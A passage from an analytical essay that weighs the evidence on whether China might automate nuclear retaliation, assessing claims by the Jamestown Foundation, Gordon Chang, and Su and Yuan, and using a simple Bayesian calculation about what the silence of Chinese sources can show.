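In April 2026 the Jamestown Foundation judged China "unlikely to maintain automated retaliation systems" under its early warning counterstrike posture. The evidence is limited, consisting mainly of the 2021 PLA Daily warning, Xi and Biden's affirmation of human control, and the retired colonel Zhou Bo's remark about higher readiness. Zhou's remark is about false alarms in general, and Xi and Biden did not specify when a person must decide. The judgement also applies only to early warning counterstrike, so it does not rule out a separate system that would wait for explosions, as Perimeter does.

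The American commentator Gordon Chang argues in *China won't rule out AI-controlled nuclear weapons*, a 2024 opinion column in The Hill, that China's refusal to discuss an American proposal on AI and nuclear launch suggests that it intends to automate launch. If it did, he adds, decapitation strikes "would no longer make sense", because killing China's leaders could set off an automatic launch.

Chang cites no Chinese text. He quotes two Americans, Richard Fisher and Brandon Weichert, on China's nuclear ambitions and the danger of losing control of AI weapons. He also treats Perimeter as already putting Russian weapons under autonomous control, but most of the evidence about its crew contradicts this.

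A country's rejection of a proposal is also weak evidence that it wants what the proposal would forbid. The United States, Britain and France voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, although all three support human control. Xi affirmed human control a few months after Chang wrote. This does not prove that China has no secret system, but it ended the silence on which Chang based his prediction.

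Chang is right that China has an incentive to automate retaliation, as Horowitz argues vulnerable nuclear powers do. But that incentive is a better reason to warn that China might automate than to predict that it will. A government with that incentive may still prefer to protect its missiles or plan to launch them early, and China appears to be pursuing both options.

Su and Yuan fall between these views. Their introduction lists "autonomous nuclear weapons systems" among Chinese interests in military AI, which a reader could take as proof of a programme. But in their conclusion they report that Chinese experts see AI in such systems as tentative and limited, and they expect human control to remain a key consideration for China. Saalman is more cautious and finds China's posture open to change. The Jamestown Foundation's prediction is better supported than the opposing one, but it warrants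 only moderate confidence.

### What silence can show

How much the absence of a Chinese advocate proves depends on how likely an advocate would have been to publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that influential people in the PLA favour automatic launch. If such support would appear in print nine times out of ten, finding none would cut the chance to about 2 per cent:

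(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02

If censorship and secrecy let it appear only three times out of ten, the same silence would cut the chance only to about 15 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

Censorship also weakens the evidence that Chinese authors oppose automatic launch, because they have reason to reject it in public whatever they think. Criticism that risks offending the authorities is therefore more informative. Zhou Bo's remark may be an example, since the Jamestown Foundation reads it as an indirect criticism of China's own posture.

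China could have an automatic retaliation programme even if no journal has published an argument for one. Scholars and engineers who publish may know little about the command system, and the people who run it have good reason not to write about it. The Jamestown Foundation warned in 2025 that surveys of open writing have "limited predictive power" because China discloses so little about how it would operate its nuclear forces.

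Chinese authors borrow from foreign sources, which makes it hard to tell whether they support or oppose automatic retaliation. Long Kun's passage on autonomous delivery systems came from Johnson, and Chinese warnings also rely on Western accounts of Petrov and Dead Hand. Su and Yuan find that some Chinese authors suggest China could copy the other countries they describe. A description of American automation may therefore be a criticism, a recommendation or a summary, and a short translated extract often does not show which.

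Even the finding of a consensus for human control rests on little evidence. Su and Yuan's footnote for it cites a single PLA Daily article from April 2019, on "autonomous decision-making" in command. The footnote may be misplaced, because the previous one cites the same article for a quotation from China's 2021 position paper. Several of their other extracts support human control, including Long and Xu's proposal, but they do not show how many Chinese officers share that view or what those who plan nuclear retaliation have recommended in private.
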